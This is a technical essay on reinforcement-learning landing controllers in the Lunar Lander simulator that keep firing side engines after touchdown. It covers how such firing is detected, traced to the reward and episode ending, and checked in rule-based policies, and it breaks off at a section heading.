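# Controllers that keep acting after they succeed: engine firing after landing and how it is removed

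## A landing controller that keeps firing its engines: the problem and its terms

A controller repeatedly reads the condition of a machine and chooses what the machine does next. Some controllers keep acting after they reach their goal. The standard example is a simulated Moon lander that settles on its legs, upright and undamaged, while its side engines keep firing. It dates from 2019, when Silva and Gombolay reported in *ProLoNets* that their landers tended to land successfully and then keep firing the left or right engine. The work appeared in 2021 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

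Silva and Gombolay reported the engine firing in a study of how to start a learning program from human advice instead of random behaviour. They wrote landing rules into a decision tree whose branches training could then adjust. For comparison, they used a method called LOKI to train an ordinary neural network, which imitated the same rules for its first 300 attempts and then learned by trial and error. Both agents kept firing their engines after landing, a habit the researchers elsewhere describe as "shuffling left-right". They report this in an appendix to explain why they added checks on the landing legs to the rules. It is good evidence that the habit occurs in two quite different kinds of learner, though it gives little indication of how common the habit is. The two agents shared their starting rules and their simulator, so either could be the source.

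### The simulated lander

The simulator is Lunar Lander, which Oleg Klimov created for Gym, OpenAI's collection of test problems for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward). The Farama Foundation now maintains it in Gym's successor, Gymnasium. Researchers still use this old, simple environment. For example, Yang (2026) trained landers on the current version, LunarLander-v3, in *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*.

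As the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation sets out, the controller receives eight numbers at every step, which together make up the state:

- the horizontal and vertical position, measured from a landing pad at (0, 0)
- the horizontal and vertical velocity
- the tilt angle and the angular velocity
- two contact flags, one for each leg, equal to 1 while that leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise

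The controller picks one of four actions in reply: do nothing, fire the left side engine, fire the main engine, or fire the right side engine. Doing nothing is the idle action. (A continuous variant replaces the four actions with throttle settings, and there the idle action is a whole range. The side engines stay off for any sideways command between −0.5 and 0.5, and the main engine for any command below zero.)

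A policy is the function that picks an action from the current state. It can be a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights. A rule-based policy is a set of if-then conditions, a decision tree or a short program, whether a person, a learning algorithm or a language model wrote it. In the older v2 release, the environment's source file, *lunar_lander.py*, contains a small rule-based policy. It calculates how much the lander needs to turn and slow down, then fires the main engine if slowing down is more urgent, or a side engine if turning is. Once either leg touches the ground, the policy sets the needed turn to zero, so the side engines cannot fire.

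Other designers have built in much the same stop. *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025) starts from landing rules in plain English, one of which allows the side engines only while the lander is off the ground. Yang's method scores each action by whether it moves the lander's velocities toward chosen target values, and Yang set those targets so that leaving the engines off scores best once a leg has touched down. This suggests that people expect to have to tell a controller to stop after landing, though it doesn't prove that these designers had watched a lander fire on the pad.

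### Reward, return and the end of an episode

After each step the simulator hands back a reward, a single number. The code first gives the state a score, here called Φ:

$$\Phi(s) = -100\sqrt{x^2+y^2} \;-\; 100\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2} \;-\; 100\,|\theta| \;+\; 10\,c_L + 10\,c_R$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the position, $v_x$ and $v_y$ the velocities, $\theta$ the tilt, and $c_L$ and $c_R$ the two contact flags. A lander scores higher when it is nearer the pad, slower, more upright, and on its legs. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in that score, less the cost of any engine that fired:

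$$r = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - 0.30\,m - 0.03\,d$$

with $m = 1$ if the main engine fired and $d = 1$ if a side engine did.

The code gives reward only for changes in Φ, so a leg adds 10 points once, when it touches down, and loses them if it lifts off again. A comment in the source file gives this as the purpose of the term. According to the Farama Foundation's summary, the reward increases by 10 points for each leg in contact, which is easy to misread as 20 points for every step the lander stands on the ground.

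One landing attempt is an episode. It starts with the lander at the top centre of the screen, under a random push, and it can terminate in three ways:

- the body of the lander hits the ground, which counts as a crash
- the lander drifts out of view to the left or right
- the lander comes to rest, on the pad or off it

The environment counts the lander as having "come to rest" when Box2D, the underlying physics engine, puts its body to "sleep", which happens once the body has stopped moving. On the last step of a terminated episode, a fixed reward replaces the usual one: −100 for crashing or leaving the view, and +100 for coming to rest. If none of these has happened after 1,000 steps (20 simulated seconds at 50 steps per second), a time limit cuts the episode off and the lander gets neither fixed reward.

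An ending caused by what happened in the episode is called a termination, and an ending caused by a time limit is called a truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that a time limit keeps an agent from wandering in circles forever. The limit is not part of the task, and the eight numbers that describe the lander don't include the elapsed time, so the policy can't tell how close the limit is.

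The difference matters for learning because no more reward follows a termination, while after a truncation the lander would have carried on. The learning algorithm should therefore add an estimate of the reward the lander would have received after a truncation. Versions of Gym before 0.26 reported both endings through one "done" signal, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* describes mishandled time limits as a common problem in code that relied on that signal.

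The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the environment counts an episode as solved at 200 points or more. Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted version. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning*, the return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that shrinks each later reward. Silva and Gombolay used γ = 0.99. At that setting the 100 points for coming to rest are worth about 37 when they lie 100 steps ahead, and about 5 when they lie 300 steps ahead. The 200-point threshold ignores discounting, so the number that a researcher reports and the number that the algorithm tries to increase are different quantities.

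### What counts as a residual action

A residual action is one that a controller keeps taking after it has reached its goal, even though the action no longer serves that goal.

The phrase "after it has reached its goal" requires a definition of the goal. The environment's own test is unsuitable because the episode ends when the lander comes to rest, leaving no later steps in which the engines could fire. A lander whose side engines keep nudging it may also never pass the test, and by that standard Silva and Gombolay's landers had not finished landing. A more useful definition would be that both legs are on the ground, the body is intact and nearly upright, and the velocities are close to zero. Whoever runs the test has to decide how close is close enough, and should write that down before starting to count.

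The phrase "no longer serves the goal" is needed because some firing after contact is useful. The hand-written controller in *lunar_lander.py* can still fire the main engine after a leg has touched the ground, if the lander is dropping too fast. A lander with only one leg down is still landing, and a burst that steadies it can help it land. Once the lander is standing on the pad, a side engine has nothing left to correct, because the pad is flat and the simulator applies wind and turbulence only while both legs are off the ground. Firing after a landing outside the pad is harder to classify, since the terrain there can slope.

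Residual action is easy to confuse with failure at the task, because both can end with the episode truncated at the step limit. Yang counted an episode as a success only if it ended with the lander at rest. In wind, Yang's landers succeeded in 84.6% of episodes, and about half of the failures reached the step limit before the lander had touched the ground. Those landers had not yet landed, so their engine firing was not residual action. A lander that touched down gently in the fourth second and then fired its side engines for the remaining sixteen seconds could reach the same limit and count as the same kind of failure. Neither the success rate nor the number of truncated episodes distinguishes the two cases, so someone has to check where the lander was when time ran out.

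The other neighbouring problem, which Yang also mentions, occurs when an agent exploits a loophole in the reward and collects a high return without doing the task. A lander with a residual action has done the task, and the extra firing need not earn it anything, but the two problems can look identical from outside. If the simulator gave ten points per leg at every step, as a hasty reader might conclude from the summary, a lander could stand on the pad, fire a side engine often enough to stay "awake", and collect nearly twenty points a step until the time limit. Firing would then earn the most points of anything it could do. Under the actual code, standing still on two legs earns nothing after the first touch, so this loophole can't explain the firing in Lunar Lander. In an unfamiliar environment, it would be one of the first things to check.

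### When the extra firing is wasteful and when it is unsafe

In the simulator, a residual action is only wasteful, because fuel is infinite and the engines do not wear out. Each step of side-engine firing lowers the score by 0.03 points, and the episode may continue for many steps in which nothing useful happens.

On a physical vehicle, the same behaviour at least uses up propellant. It becomes unsafe when it can move the vehicle out of the safe state it has reached, or when the exhaust can damage something. According to *Overview of Guidance, Navigation and Control System of the TeamIndus lunar lander* (2019), which describes a planned Moon lander, a main engine firing very close to the surface can erode the soil and throw dust onto the solar panels, reducing their power, and the interaction between jet and ground can damage the engine. Erosion becomes very high below about half a metre,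 so the design calls for cutting the engine at 2 metres to leave a wide margin. For that lander, even a short burst after touchdown would be well inside the range the designers wanted to avoid. Engines that keep firing can also move the vehicle, as happened in April 1967, when those of the American lander Surveyor 3 failed to shut down at the planned height of 4 metres. The craft rebounded from the Moon twice before it settled, as JPL's *Surveyor III Preliminary Science Results* (1967) records.

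Whether a residual action needs urgent attention therefore depends as much on the machine as on the policy controlling it. A side engine that only makes a simulated lander shuffle might tip over a real lander that has landed on a slope.

Removing the habit takes four steps, and the order matters:

1. Find it, by watching what the controller does after success or by reading its rules.
2. Trace the cause, which may lie in the rules, in the reward, or in the way training episodes end.
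3. Choose a remedy. The candidates are a check in the rules, a changed reward, changed training episodes, and a guard outside the policy that blocks the action.
4. Test again, on whole landings as well as on the seconds after touchdown. A condition that keeps the engines off after contact can also keep them off when a lander has bounced on one leg and needs them.

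## Finding the unwanted actions: tests and inspection of the rules

Most studies judge a landing controller by its average return, but the average hardly changes when a lander wastes fuel on the ground. Suppose three landers touch down on the pad at step 300 with 130 points each, and then behave differently:

| After touchdown | Engine cost | Bonus for coming to rest | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
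| Rests at once | 0 | +100 | about 230 |
| Fires a side engine for 200 steps, then rests | −6 | +100 | about 224 |
| Fires a side engine until the time limit | −21 | none | about 109 |

(Small movements on the pad barely affect these totals, because the changes in Φ cancel if the lander ends up where it started.)

The lander that fires uselessly for 200 steps, or four seconds, still easily passes the 200-point threshold. The 6 points it loses would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in scores. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 214 ± 27 for landers trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for training neural networks by trial and error).

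Firing until the time limit lowers the score much more, mainly because the lander never comes to rest and so misses the bonus. Even so, if the other landings all score 230, nearly a quarter of landings could end this way before the average fell below 200.

### What to measure after touchdown

The measurements start at the first stable contact. This can be defined as the first step at which both legs are on the ground and stay there for the next ten steps, with the tilt and speeds below fixed limits. The ten-step wait excludes bounces. The limits need some care because the simulator scales its readings by different factors. By the Farama Foundation's conversion factors, a reading of 0.05 means 0.25 units per second for horizontal speed, 0.375 units per second for vertical speed, and 0.125 radians per second for rotation.

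Four measurements then expose the habit:

- the number of steps after first stable contact on which the controller picks anything other than the idle action
- the number of steps from first contact to rest
- the share of episodes that the time limit ends, counted separately for landers on the ground and landers still in the air
- the fuel used on the ground, at the reward's price for each engine

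The count of non-idle actions is the most direct of these measures. The time to rest is useful for a lander that fires only occasionally, since its count may be low even though it never settles. Total episode length gives a quick first warning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) gives 150 to 250 steps as the time a well-trained agent needs to land, so a lander that regularly takes 600 should be inspected more closely.

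The episode stops when the lander comes to rest, so the log doesn't include what the controller would have done next. The tester can find this out by giving the policy the final state again and noting which action it outputs.

Logging where the lander spends its time also helps. *TripleTree* (2020) collected 100,000 observations from the highest-performing lander in a public repository of trained agents. The observations clustered in a column above the pad and on the ground, where the policy was making "slow positional corrections". So even this high-scoring lander kept moving after touchdown. Whether those corrections are residual actions depends on the goal the tester wrote down. Sliding toward the centre of the pad earns points under Φ, but it is unnecessary if the lander is already standing on the pad.

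Watching the lander can also reveal unwanted firing, because the simulator draws the exhaust. In RLAI's *Lunar Lander with Continuous Control*, Matthew Gerber describes training a lander for 50,000 episodes on the version with throttle settings. He replaced the standard reward with a simpler one that penalizes nonzero position, speed or tilt and rewards leftover fuel if the lander finishes in a good state. On video, most of the landings were good, but the lander had "not learned to fully shut down its engines after landing".

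This is one agent from one random seed, and Gerber gives no count of the extra firing. The result is still informative because Gerber's lander, unlike Silva and Gombolay's agents, had no rules to imitate and a reward that favoured saving fuel, yet it fired anyway. Gerber suggests that more training or different models might stop the extra firing. But his lander had already trained for up to 25 million steps, given the limit of 500 steps per episode, while the PPO landers of Guo and colleagues trained for one million.

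Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, automate the task of watching how a controller behaves. In their system, a language model that can read images writes control programs, then receives each program's score and pictures of its behavior. They argue that scores alone give partial information and little guidance on what to fix. That seems right for residual actions, because a return of 109 could come from a lander that fires on the pad or from one that hovers above it, and the two need different repairs.

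### How published studies define success

The usefulness of a success rate depends on how a study defines success, and definitions differ. The table compares three studies of Lunar Lander with a study of simulated rocket landing, *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026).

| Study | A landing succeeds if | What the success rate misses |
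|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | the return is at least 200 | several seconds of firing on the pad; the difference between a near miss and a crash |
| Yang | the episode ends with the lander at rest | how long the lander fired before it rested |
| Turchetta and colleagues | the episode ends in a landing, and not in a crash, an exit from the map or a timeout | how long the lander fired before it rested |
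| *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* | the rocket touches down slowly and close to the centre of the pad | everything after touchdown, because the episode ends there |

The rocket study ran 100,000 test episodes, but each one stopped too early to contain a residual action, so running more like them would not help.

The 200-point definition causes a subtler problem, which appears in the results of Guo and colleagues. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write and revise landing programs, and selected programs by average return over ten episodes. Their best program averaged 143.6 points and succeeded in 70% of episodes, while PPO averaged 214 points and succeeded in 60%. They interpret this as a trade-off in which the program lands more reliably and PPO scores higher.

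The average scores make that reading doubtful. If 70% of the program's episodes scored at least 200, the other 30% averaged at most 12 points, which suggests that some of them were crashes. For PPO, even if the successful 60% averaged as high as 280, the other 40% must have averaged about 115. That is high for a crash and close to the 109 points of a lander that stands on the pad and fires until time runs out. The averages suggest that many of PPO's "failures" landed safely. They can't prove that these landers kept firing, but the measurements above would show whether they did. The gap in success rates is also small, since 70% against 60% over ten episodes is a difference of one episode.

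Yang's definition gives a firmer bound on how often landers keep firing until the time limit. Without wind, Yang's PPO landers came to rest in 98.8% of episodes, so they can have done this in at most 1.2%. Yang also tuned the training settings, while Guo and colleagues used defaults, so the definition alone may not explain the gap between 98.8% and 60%. Landers trained with DQN, an older algorithm, came to rest in only 57.2% of episodes. In the rest, they might have crashed, hovered or stood on the pad firing.

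Turchetta and colleagues come closest to separating these outcomes, because they count crashes and exits from the map as well as landings. In one of their test groups, 72.2% of episodes ended in a landing, 16.6% in a crash and 2.4% off the map. The remaining 8.8% must have run to the 2,000-step limit. If they had also recorded whether the legs were on the ground at that point, they would have had a test for residual actions.

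### Putting a landed state through the rules

A tester can check a rule-based policy for engine firing after landing without running the simulator. The tester writes down the eight readings of a lander that has finished landing, follows the rules by hand, and sees which action they give.

Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of their best program, which makes a good exercise. It divides the descent into three phases by height. At low altitude, where $y$ is 0.2 or less, it applies these rules in order:

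1. If the vertical velocity is below −0.2, fire the main engine.
2. If $x$ is above 0.1, fire the right side engine.
3. If $x$ is below −0.1, fire the left side engine.
4. Otherwise, do nothing.

The pad runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so a lander standing upright and motionless at $x = 0.15$, with both legs down, needs no further action. Rule 1 doesn't apply because the lander's vertical velocity is zero, but rule 2 fires the right engine because the lander is beyond 0.1. The lander is still beyond 0.1 on the next step, so the engine fires again, and this repeats at every step. Half the width of the pad lies in the zones where rule 2 or rule 3 applies.

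The program's comment on these two rules describes them as a fine adjustment of position, which suggests that the firing should at least stop once the lander has slid back toward the centre. It would not. By the force calculation in *lunar_lander.py*, the right engine pushes an upright lander toward larger $x$, away from the centre, so any sliding keeps rule 2 true. (That file is the v2 code and Guo and colleagues used v3, but the Farama Foundation lists no change to the engines between the two.)

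The rules have a different fault in a second landed state, when the lander is standing on a hillside. The simulator measures $y$ from the height of the pad, and the terrain elsewhere can rise well above 0.2. A lander standing at $y = 0.3$ therefore gets the excerpt's mid-altitude rules, which fire a side engine whenever the tilt exceeds 0.05 radians. If the slope is steep enough to keep the lander tilted beyond that limit, the engine keeps firing.

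These results apply only to the excerpt. According to its caption, the full program also handles angular velocity and leg contact, so it may well detect a landing before it applies these rules. The full program has 59 lines and its code is public, so anyone who wants to use it can repeat the exercise on all of it.

Testing a single state is less reassuring when a rule-based policy calculates an engine setting instead of naming an action. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) presents such a decision tree for the lander with throttle settings, and recommends testing it on chosen edge cases. On one branch, for a lander whose left leg is off the ground, the side-engine command is 9.8 times the tilt, minus 0.5. For an upright lander, that gives −0.5, the edge of the range in which the side engines stay off. A tilt of a thousandth of a radian in one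 direction switches the left engine on. A tester who tried only the upright case would see the side engines off and miss this firing.

### Checking every landed state at once

The remedy for unlucky test states is to check all of them together. The tester first defines the set of landed states, here called $L$:

$$L = \{\, s : c_L = c_R = 1,\;\; |x| \le 0.2,\;\; |v_x|, |v_y|, |\theta|, |\omega| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

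where $\omega$ is the angular velocity and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance (in practice, one for each reading). The policy $\pi$ has the habit somewhere in $L$ if

$$\exists\, s \in L : \;\pi(s) \neq \text{idle}$$

For a decision tree with simple thresholds, this mostly means comparing ranges. Each leaf of the tree covers the states that satisfy all the conditions on the path down to it. The tester intersects that region with $L$. If the overlap is empty, no landed state reaches the leaf. If there is an overlap and the leaf's action is not idle, the overlap is the set of landed states in which that leaf fires the engines. For rule 2 in the excerpt, that set is every landed state with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.2.

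Longer programs, or trees with formulas in them, call for a solver, which is software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The tester gives it the policy, the definition of $L$ and the condition that the action is not idle. Any state the solver finds can be used as a test case. A proof that no such state exists covers every state in $L$, including those that no simulated landing produced.

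The check's reliability depends on how $L$ is defined. If the definition is too narrow, it excludes a lander that rests at a slight tilt. If it is too wide, the solver may find states that no real landing could reach, such as a lander high above the pad with both legs "on the ground". Replaying each reported state in the simulator filters out these impossible states.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls a question "step-wise" if it concerns one decision at a time. Whether the controller ever fires when landed is a step-wise question, so answering it requires no model of how the lander moves. "Multi-step" questions, such as whether a lander will ever crash, require a model of the environment as well as the policy, and they quickly take too much computation to answer. Whether the lander reaches a landed state is also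 a multi-step question, and ordinary test flights remain the practical way to answer it.

### Neural networks, and trees that imitate them

A neural network has no readable rules, but a solver can in principle run the same check on it. One approach searches for a landed state that triggers an engine. Another calculates outer bounds on the network's outputs over the whole of $L$. If every output within those bounds selects the idle action, the network passes. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the software splits $L$ into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

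Marzari and colleagues explain that finding one bad state is NP-hard, which means that the worst-case time for known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Mapping all the bad states exactly is harder still. In their comparison on Lunar Lander, approximate methods took between 12 and 85 seconds to map about three quarters of the states where the network picked a prohibited action. Such a map is a good guide to where the habit occurs, but a tester can't use it to show that the habit is gone, because about a quarter of the bad region is missing. Policies with an internal memory are a further open problem, since their actions depend on the whole flight so far as well as the current readings.

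An older way round the difficulty is to train a decision tree to imitate the network and then check the tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER. It works in rounds:

1. The network controls the machine, and the method records each state along with the network's action.
2. A learning algorithm fits a decision tree to those records.
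3. The tree takes over the controls. The method records the states that the tree gets into, along with the action that the network would have chosen there.
4. The algorithm fits a new tree to all the records so far, and the process repeats from step 3.

VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, measured as the network's expected return minus the return after the worst possible action.

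In one experiment that closely parallels the lander, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes for a simplified version of the video game Pong. The tree got a perfect score over 50 games, but a solver called Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. They added one node at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and Z3 then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

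The proof applies only to the tree, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to use the tree as the controller instead of the network. Bastani and colleagues note that the network didn't share this fault, but that they couldn't tell whether it had others.

VIPER's weighting would tend to give landed states a low priority, because a wrong action after a safe landing usually does little harm compared with one just before touchdown. The tree may therefore copy the network least faithfully in the states where residual actions occur. Imitation can also introduce a new failure to finish the landing. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), a small tree fitted to a trained lander's choices flew close to the pad and then hovered above it until time ran out. It landed only after further training in which it flew the lander itself.

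### Repeating the tests after a repair

After applying a remedy, the engineer has to rerun the same tests from the same starting conditions. Yang's evaluation is a useful model. Each method flew 200 final test episodes with fixed random seeds that set the disturbances, so every policy faced identical conditions. Yang also trained each method ten times, which matters because an unwanted action that is absent from one trained copy may appear in another. Copies can differ widely. With wind, PPO's success rate was 81.2%, with a standard deviation of 26.3 percentage points across the ten copies.

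The second round should also include harder landings:

- Wind. It can't disturb a standing lander in this simulator, but it does produce more crooked, off-centre and bouncing arrivals, in which a repair that shuts the engines off too early would do harm.
- Slopes. A good lander rarely meets one, so the tester may have to start some episodes just above the hills on either side of the pad.
- Landings near the edges of the pad. The excerpt from Guo and colleagues would pass any test in which every lander came down within 0.1 of the centre.

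The comparison should include crash rates and touchdown speeds as well as the measurements on the ground. If the engine never fires after touchdown in 200 landings, the true rate of such firing could still be as high as about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a rule-based policy, checking every state in $L$ removes this uncertainty for those states.

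## Tracing the cause to the reward and the end of the episode

A lander may keep firing its engines after touchdown for two reasons, and measurements on the ground look the same in both cases. The reward may be the same whether or not the engines fire, so it provides no signal to remove the firing. Or stopping may earn a higher reward, but the learner never discovers this because it rarely stops long enough to receive it.

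The fix depends on the cause. If the controller earns the same reward whether it fires the engine or leaves it off, a small fuel penalty can break the tie. A larger reward for stopping may not help a controller that has never received the existing one.

Two checks separate the causes, and the return calculation should come first because it needs no training data:

1. Start from a landed state and compute the return of a controller that stops and of one that keeps firing, using the exact reward code and the discount factor from training. If the two are equal, the reward is indifferent. If firing earns more, the reward is paying for the habit.
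2. If stopping earns more, look at what the learner experienced during training. Count how often it stopped for long enough to receive the difference. If it almost never did, the reward for stopping is undiscovered.

Lunar Lander's code is public, so anyone can do the return calculation for it. The only complicated part is the 100-point bonus for coming to rest, because its timing depends on the physics engine.

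### The half-second before the bonus

Lunar Lander treats a landing as finished and gives the bonus when Box2D, its physics engine, puts the lander's body to sleep. Box2D's manual, *dynamics.md*, explains that simulating bodies takes a lot of computation, so Box2D stops simulating those that have come to rest.

Box2D's author, Erin Catto, in *b2Island.cpp*, gives every body a timer. After each step the engine checks a whole group of connected bodies together, which here means the hull and both legs:

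- If a body is moving or turning faster than a set limit, its timer goes back to zero and the whole group stays awake.
- If a body is under both limits, its timer grows by the length of the step.
- When the lowest timer in the group reaches the required time, the whole group goes to sleep, provided the engine has also finished correcting small errors in the joints and contacts.

Catto, in *b2Settings.h*, sets the limits at 0.01 metres per second and 2 degrees per second, and the required time at half a second. Catto (2019), in *b2_common.h*, keeps the same values for version 2.4.1, so the choice between these versions makes no difference here. At 50 steps per second, a lander therefore has to stay within both limits for 25 steps in a row to earn its 100 points.

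None of the eight numbers the policy receives shows the timer. A lander that has been still for 24 steps gives the same readings as one that has just stopped, although a burst from a side engine would set the first one back much further.

### What stopping and firing are worth

The figures from here on are calculations from the published code, unless a source is named for them. Suppose that a lander is standing still on the pad with both legs down. Its score Φ no longer changes, so only the engine costs and the bonus matter. With γ = 0.99, stopping at once is worth

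$$100\,\gamma^{25} \approx 78$$

and firing a side engine for ever, at 0.03 points a step, is worth

$$-\frac{0.03}{1-\gamma} = -3$$

The standard reward favours stopping over firing on the spot by about 81 points. The discount factor affects the size of this gap, but stopping is always worth more because its value is always positive and the value of firing is always negative.

Firing the main engine carries a penalty of 0.30 points a step, ten times that of a side engine. An average burst is also stronger than gravity, so it lifts the lander off the pad. Continued firing of the main engine is hard to overlook, which may be why the reports of firing after landing concern side engines.

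The figure of −3 assumes that the lander stays in place, which is roughly true if the left and right engines alternate, as in the "shuffling left-right" that Silva and Gombolay described. A lander that fires the same side engine at every step slides sideways, accelerating at about 1 metre per second squared, and leaves the pad about two seconds after starting from the centre. The sum then has to include the change in Φ caused by this movement.

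This matters most for a lander standing off-centre, because Φ rises by about 10 points for every metre it moves toward the middle of the pad. Take a lander at rest 1.5 metres from the centre. It could stop there, or it could slide to the centre and then stop, which takes about 113 extra steps and 2 points of fuel:

| Discount factor | Stop at once | Slide to the centre, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 78 | less than 40 |
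| γ = 1 | 100 | about 113 |

At γ = 0.99, delaying the bonus loses much more than the 15 points gained by moving. Without discounting, the slide earns more, so the reward does favor firing after touchdown. The "slow positional corrections" in the *TripleTree* data could be this kind of rewarded movement if the agent's discount factor was close to 1. Any repeat of the calculation should use the discount factor from the training settings, because a different one can reverse the answer.

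### Does a single burst restart the timer?

A learner that fires only now and then might still collect the bonus, because a burst does not always reset the timer to zero. The manual says that applying an impulse wakes a body, but in Box2D's *b2Body.h*, waking a body resets its timer only if the body was asleep. If the lander is still awake, the timer restarts only if the burst leaves some part of it moving faster than the limits.

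Whether that happens depends on four quantities:

- **Mass.** The shapes and densities in *lunar_lander.py* give a total of about 4.96 kg.
- **Strength of the burst.** A side engine delivers a sideways impulse of between 0.18 and 0.30 newton-seconds, which varies at random from one step to the next.
- **Friction.** The ground has a friction coefficient of 0.1. The legs have no setting of their own, so they take the default of 0.2 from Box2D's *b2Fixture.h*. The formula in Box2D's *b2Contact.h* combines the two as the square root of their product, about 0.14. Friction can therefore absorb about 0.14 newton-seconds in one step.
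- **What is left.** An average burst of 0.24 exceeds friction by 0.10 newton-seconds, enough to move the lander at 0.02 metres per second. That is twice the limit.

About 8% of bursts are weak enough to leave the lander under the limit, if we treat it as one rigid block. The true share could be different because the actual model has legs on sprung joints, and a side engine also twists the hull. Still, the assumption that every burst restarts the timer seems close to correct.

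### How long a learner waits for the bonus

PPO, the algorithm behind most of the landers discussed so far, draws its actions at random during training, with probabilities that the policy sets. A lander standing still produces the same readings at every step, so a policy without memory gives the idle action the same probability $p$ each time. If every burst restarts the timer, the average wait for 25 idle steps in a row is

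$$E = \frac{p^{-25}-1}{1-p}$$

The table applies this formula to several idle probabilities. For each, it also gives the chance that a lander touching down at step 300 comes to rest before the 1,000-step limit, and the discounted value of standing on the pad under that policy.

| Share of steps idle | Average wait in steps | Chance of resting in time | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | certain | 78 |
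| 90% | 129 | over 99% | 39 |
| 75% | about 5,300 | about 12% | about 1 |
| 50% | about 67 million | about 1 in 100,000 | −1.5 |
| 0% | never rests | none | −3 |

Allowing for the 8% of bursts that are harmless shortens the wait to about 110 steps for the 90% policy, 3,000 for the 75% policy and 11 million for the 50% policy. The wait is still too long for the lander that idles half the time to earn the bonus.

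The last column shows that training can stall because a half-idle policy gains little from idling more until it is idle about 75% of the time. Moving from 50% idle to 75% adds only about 2 points, while moving from 75% to 90% adds about 38.

For that learner, replacing one burst with an idle step saves 0.03 points and is very unlikely to lead to the bonus. The saving is also hard to detect, because firing causes swings in Φ more than ten times as large as the fuel penalty. An average burst sets the lander moving, which lowers Φ by about 0.4 points, and Φ recovers on the next step when friction stops the lander. A learner can average out these swings over many samples, but the incentive to stop firing is weak.

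Algorithms that explore in other ways can have the same problem. DQN usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose it rates firing highest on the pad and picks one action in ten at random. The lander then idles on one step in forty, and the chance that any given 25 steps are all idle is about 1 in 10⁴⁰. A run that long will practically never happen by chance, so the learner must first change its rating of the idle action for some other reason.

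Some learners do get past the barrier. In Yang's tests without wind, the typical PPO run reached a 90% success rate after about 520,000 training steps, where success meant coming to rest. The table only shows what happens to a policy that reaches the ground with a given idle probability. A network that has learned to leave its engines off in the last moments of a gentle descent may tend to keep them off on the pad, where the readings are similar, and so start near the top of the table. This explanation is plausible, but Yang didn't test it.

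Starting from human rules doesn't guarantee a high idle probability either. Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, the later title of the *ProLoNets* paper, give each leaf of their decision tree a weight for every action. A function called softmax then turns the weights into probabilities, making each one proportional to $e$ raised to its weight. A freshly written "do nothing" leaf has a weight of 1 for idling and 0 for each of the three engines. Even if the tree is completely certain that this leaf applies, the idle probability is

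$$\frac{e}{e+3} \approx 48\%$$

At that rate the average wait for the bonus is more than 200 million steps. Training can raise the weights and so sharpen the choice, but the lander would begin in the region where the bonus is invisible. (The worked example in the same paper leaves out the final softmax, and without it the probability would be 100%. The figure therefore depends on which version the researchers' code follows.)

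Silva and Gombolay trained with PPO at γ = 0.99 on the Gym lander, so the return calculation applies to their agents. The firing probably began in the starting rules, which lacked a check on the legs. The natural explanation for why training failed to remove it is that the agents never discovered the bonus. This remains a hypothesis because Silva and Gombolay don't report how often their landers idled on the pad. It could also explain the behavior of Matthew Gerber's lander, which earned its reward for leftover fuel only if it finished in a good state.

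### What to look for in the training record

The calculation shows that a learner could miss the bonus. Confirming that a particular learner did miss it takes evidence from its training:

- **Episodes that ended at rest.** If the log contains hardly any, the learner had almost no examples of the bonus to learn from. It helps to look at early and late training separately, because a learner can find the bonus and later lose the behaviour.
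- **The longest run of idle steps after touchdown.** A lander that regularly manages 20 is close to discovering the bonus. One that never gets past 5 is in the lower half of the table.
- **The probability of idling in a landed state.** For a softmax policy, the engineer can read this directly from the output and look up the expected wait.

The engineer can then check that the missing reward is available by letting the trained policy land, overriding it with the idle action for about 25 steps, and recording the reward. Many algorithms, including PPO, also train a second function, the critic, to predict the return from each state. If the forced stop earns about 78 discounted points while the critic predicts something near zero for the same state, the learner's own behaviour has been keeping it from a reward that exists. The low prediction is not an error, because the critic predicts the return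 of the current policy.

If the record shows that the lander came to rest thousands of times and it still fires its engines, it had already found the bonus. The engineer should then check whether the network can tell a landed state from the last moment of flight, and whether the algorithm maximizes something besides the reward.

Another useful test is to run the finished policy in two ways, once with actions sampled at random as in training and once with the most probable action at every step. A policy that idles with 60% probability will almost never come to rest when its actions are sampled, but it stops at once when it always takes the most probable action. If the firing disappears in the second run, the cause is leftover randomness. If it remains, firing is the policy's most probable action in at least some landed states.

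Yang tested every method by always taking its most probable or highest-rated action. The PPO landers came to rest in 98.8% of episodes under this rule, but they may have done so less often during training, when the same policies drew actions at random.

### When the reward is indifferent

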